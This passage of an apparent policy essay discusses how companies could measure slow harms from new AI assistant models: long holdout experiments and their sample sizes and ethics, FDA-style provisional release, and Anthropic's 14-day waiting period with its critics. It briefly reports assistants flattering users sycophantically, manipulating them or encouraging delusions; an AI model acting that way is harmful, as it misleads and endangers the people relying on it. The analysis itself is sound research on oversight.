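The company could study each new model separately by keeping one group on it and another on the old model for a year after release. With 235,000 people per group and a release every five months, up to three pairs of groups would overlap, involving 1.4 million people. The company would also have to keep every old model running. Each result would describe a model that the company had stopped offering to most users seven months earlier.

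That result would still be valuable if it applied to later models, which is more likely when the experiment varies a behaviour than when it varies a whole model. A company could randomly assign users to a more or less agreeable assistant, or to one with or without memory of past conversations, and keep that difference in place through several upgrades. For surrogates, Sigerson and colleagues similarly suggest comparing experiments that work through the same mechanism. However, agreeableness in one model may not affect people as it does in another.

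Users held on the old model can also use a competitor's assistant. If 30% of them get the new model's level of risk that way, the holdout's rate of harm rises from 1 to 1.3 in 10,000. This narrows the gap between the groups and raises the number of users needed per group from 235,000 to about 530,000.

### The ethics of holding users back

The usual ethical objection to holdouts is that they deny some people an improvement. Statsig, which sells testing software, recommends in *Don’t be a Holdout holdout* creating a new holdout each cycle so that the same users don't miss out every time. That is fair, but studying slow harm requires the same people to stay in the group for a long time. A company could resolve the conflict by recruiting paid volunteers before assigning them at random, but the results would then describe only people willing to volunteer.

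The complaint also assumes that the new model is better, which the company is still trying to find out. If the new model causes a slow harm, the users held back avoid it. Releasing a model to everyone exposes far more people to the same uncertainty, usually without asking them, and leaves no comparison group. So a holdout is easiest to defend when the company does not know which version is better for users. It becomes hard to defend once there is good evidence either way, or if the old model has a known danger that the new one fixes.

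Some experiments would be wrong under any design, such as assigning people in a mental health crisis to an assistant that encourages their delusions. Researchers can use simulated users instead, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become less realistic as the simulated time gets longer and cannot reveal risks missing from the simulating model's training data. They also recommend asking people to renew their consent during a long study, because someone who agreed to share conversations about recipes may later be sharing conversations about a divorce.

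### Proposals for long-term measurement

The most specific public proposal, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), concerns feeds. Written by researchers and industry and policy experts, it proposes that platforms continuously run holdout experiments lasting 12 months or more, publish the aggregate results, and have an independent third party audit them. Platforms would also measure and publish the harm their recommendations do to at-risk groups, and disclose the metrics they use to judge their product teams. According to the institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the European Commission used concepts from these recommendations in its guidelines on protecting minors online.

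A company that runs a year-long holdout in private can stop it early, choose a favourable outcome afterwards or keep a bad result to itself, and better statistics cannot prevent this. Mandatory publication and audit would prevent most of it, as long as the auditor knows in advance which outcomes the company will measure. The proposal would also produce the collection of long experiments needed to validate surrogates. For AI assistants, a 12-month holdout would span at least two model releases, so regulators would learn about the combined effect of a company's releases but not the effect of any single model.

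Mitchell and colleagues call for data sets that follow people's conversations with AI assistants over long periods, measures of how those people change, and training methods that use the results. Anderson and colleagues propose that each provider offer at least one opt-in mode that it optimises and evaluates for long-term well-being. In that mode, the assistant may disagree with the user but must explain why and let the user overrule it. Comparing this mode with the ordinary one would give useful evidence only if a company assigned users to it at random.

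These measures cost money, and a company that adopts them alone may lose users to rivals that do not. The opening speaker at an event at Brookings (2026), a research institute in Washington, made this point about AI companions for children and argued for changing market incentives so that companies improve their designs together. The accompanying policy brief, "From Bans to Recalls", takes its title from the way regulators treat other consumer products. A recall depends on someone discovering the defect after sale, so recalls would work for slow harms only if combined with long-term measurement.

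### Provisional release

Under a provisional release, a company would publish in advance which results would make it withdraw a model, and it would have to complete a follow-up study after launch. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a similar arrangement for drugs since 1992. It can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition if the drug improves a surrogate, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The maker must then run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they fail.

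Surrogates have a mixed record in cancer drug approval. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, 22% had been withdrawn and 15% were unresolved. Only 43% had a confirmatory trial showing that patients lived longer or better, so some of the conversions rested on another surrogate.

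Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because it had reduced births before 37 weeks in one trial. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023. By then Congress had let the agency require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, since drugmakers have little reason to finish the trial quickly once they are selling the drug. Supporters of accelerated approval can fairly reply that it gave some patients effective cancer drugs years earlier.

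The drug record suggests that AI companies should start follow-up before releasing a model. A company would set its comparison groups on launch day, because it cannot create a control group after everyone has switched. It would also fix its criteria before it knows how popular the model is. A published threshold would have made it harder for OpenAI to settle for another sycophantic version of GPT-4o when it rolled back the April update.

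Suppose a company sets three criteria for withdrawal:

- Before launch, the new model flatters users more often than the old one in a withheld test.
- After six weeks, users of the new model score at least 0.05 standard deviations worse on a loneliness survey, a difference that about 6,300 respondents per group can detect.
- After six months, the follow-up has failed to rule out a 50% rise in serious harm.

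The last criterion puts the burden of proof on the company, as Spotify does with its guardrails. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 on both models, the company needs about 494,000 users per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise to 1.5 in 10,000. With a smaller study, it would probably have to withdraw a harmless model, so it has a reason to make the study large enough.

Withdrawing a model is technically easier than withdrawing a drug because a company can replace it overnight. But the company must have kept the previous model running, and users attached to the new one may be hurt by losing it. Models also have shorter lives than drugs, which stay on the market for years, so a model may be gone before its follow-up ends. The penalty for a bad result would then have to apply to the next model, for example by requiring the company to show that it has fixed the behaviour responsible. No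 AI company has yet tried a provisional release with a binding six-month follow-up, so its effect on slow harms is unknown.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A fixed waiting period is simpler to run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced one in November 2026 as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future AI systems more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such steps as a way to slow down enough to develop AI safely, but rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He also proposes a legally required waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

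Amodei wants the wait to limit how fast AI systems help build better AI systems, which is a different danger from harms that develop in users. The commitment does not restrict when the public gets the model or involve a control group. Even if staff spent the 14 days studying users, only 5% of six-month cases would have surfaced by then, on the assumption above.

Critics mostly object that the wait is too short to achieve its purpose. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that humans cannot control, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model of AI progress and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers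 keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers the wait part of a step in the right direction but believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to get more evidence from a waiting period. A developer would register a fingerprint of each model version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until a minimum period had passed. Registration fixes the starting date, so the developer cannot shorten the wait by claiming to have begun earlier. The minimum would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer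 to surface, such as problems with memory or long tasks. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a company should use a model to build its successor only after at least 90 days of public deployment, so that problems come to light in ordinary use. For slow harms, 90 days is much better than 14. If half of the six-month cases had surfaced by then, a comparison would need 470,000 users per group. But public use alone produces complaints and incident reports, and without a holdout the company couldn't tell whether the users in trouble would have been in trouble anyway.

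### The case that waiting costs more than it saves

While a new model is being tested, people keep using the older one, which may be more harmful. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the violation rate of xAI's Grok models fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. A rule that delayed each release by six months would have kept users on the more manipulative versions for longer.

Suppose a service has 100 million users and the two models' harm rates over six months are 1 and 2 in 10,000. Waiting six months prevents 10,000 cases if the new model is the worse one and causes 10,000 if it is the better one. If both are equally likely, waiting prevents no harm on average and denies users a more capable assistant for six months. Waiting makes sense only if the new model is more likely to be worse, or if its possible harms are larger or harder to reverse than those of the old one. A company that waited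 while its competitors did not would also lose users to models that nobody had tested for slow harm, leaving them no safer.

A broader version of the argument concerns stopping AI research altogether. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on a long decline. That may be a serious objection to a pause of years, but delaying one product by weeks would not end the investment boom.

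The strongest reply to the case for speed is that a company can release a model and measure its effects at the same time. Most of the drawbacks of delay described above come from making everyone wait. A 1% holdout on the same service would delay the new model for one million people and give it to the other 99 million immediately. One million is more than four times the 235,000 users that a six-month comparison needs in each group. The 99 million would still be exposed to any slow harm while the study ran. If the model doubled the rate of a harm from 1 in 10,000, there would be about 9,900 extra cases before the result arrived. A company that suspects a specific, irreversible harm, for instance because the model did badly on a test of flattery, therefore has good reason to delay the release as well. For an ordinary upgrade with no such warning, a holdout that starts on the day of release is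 probably the better choice.
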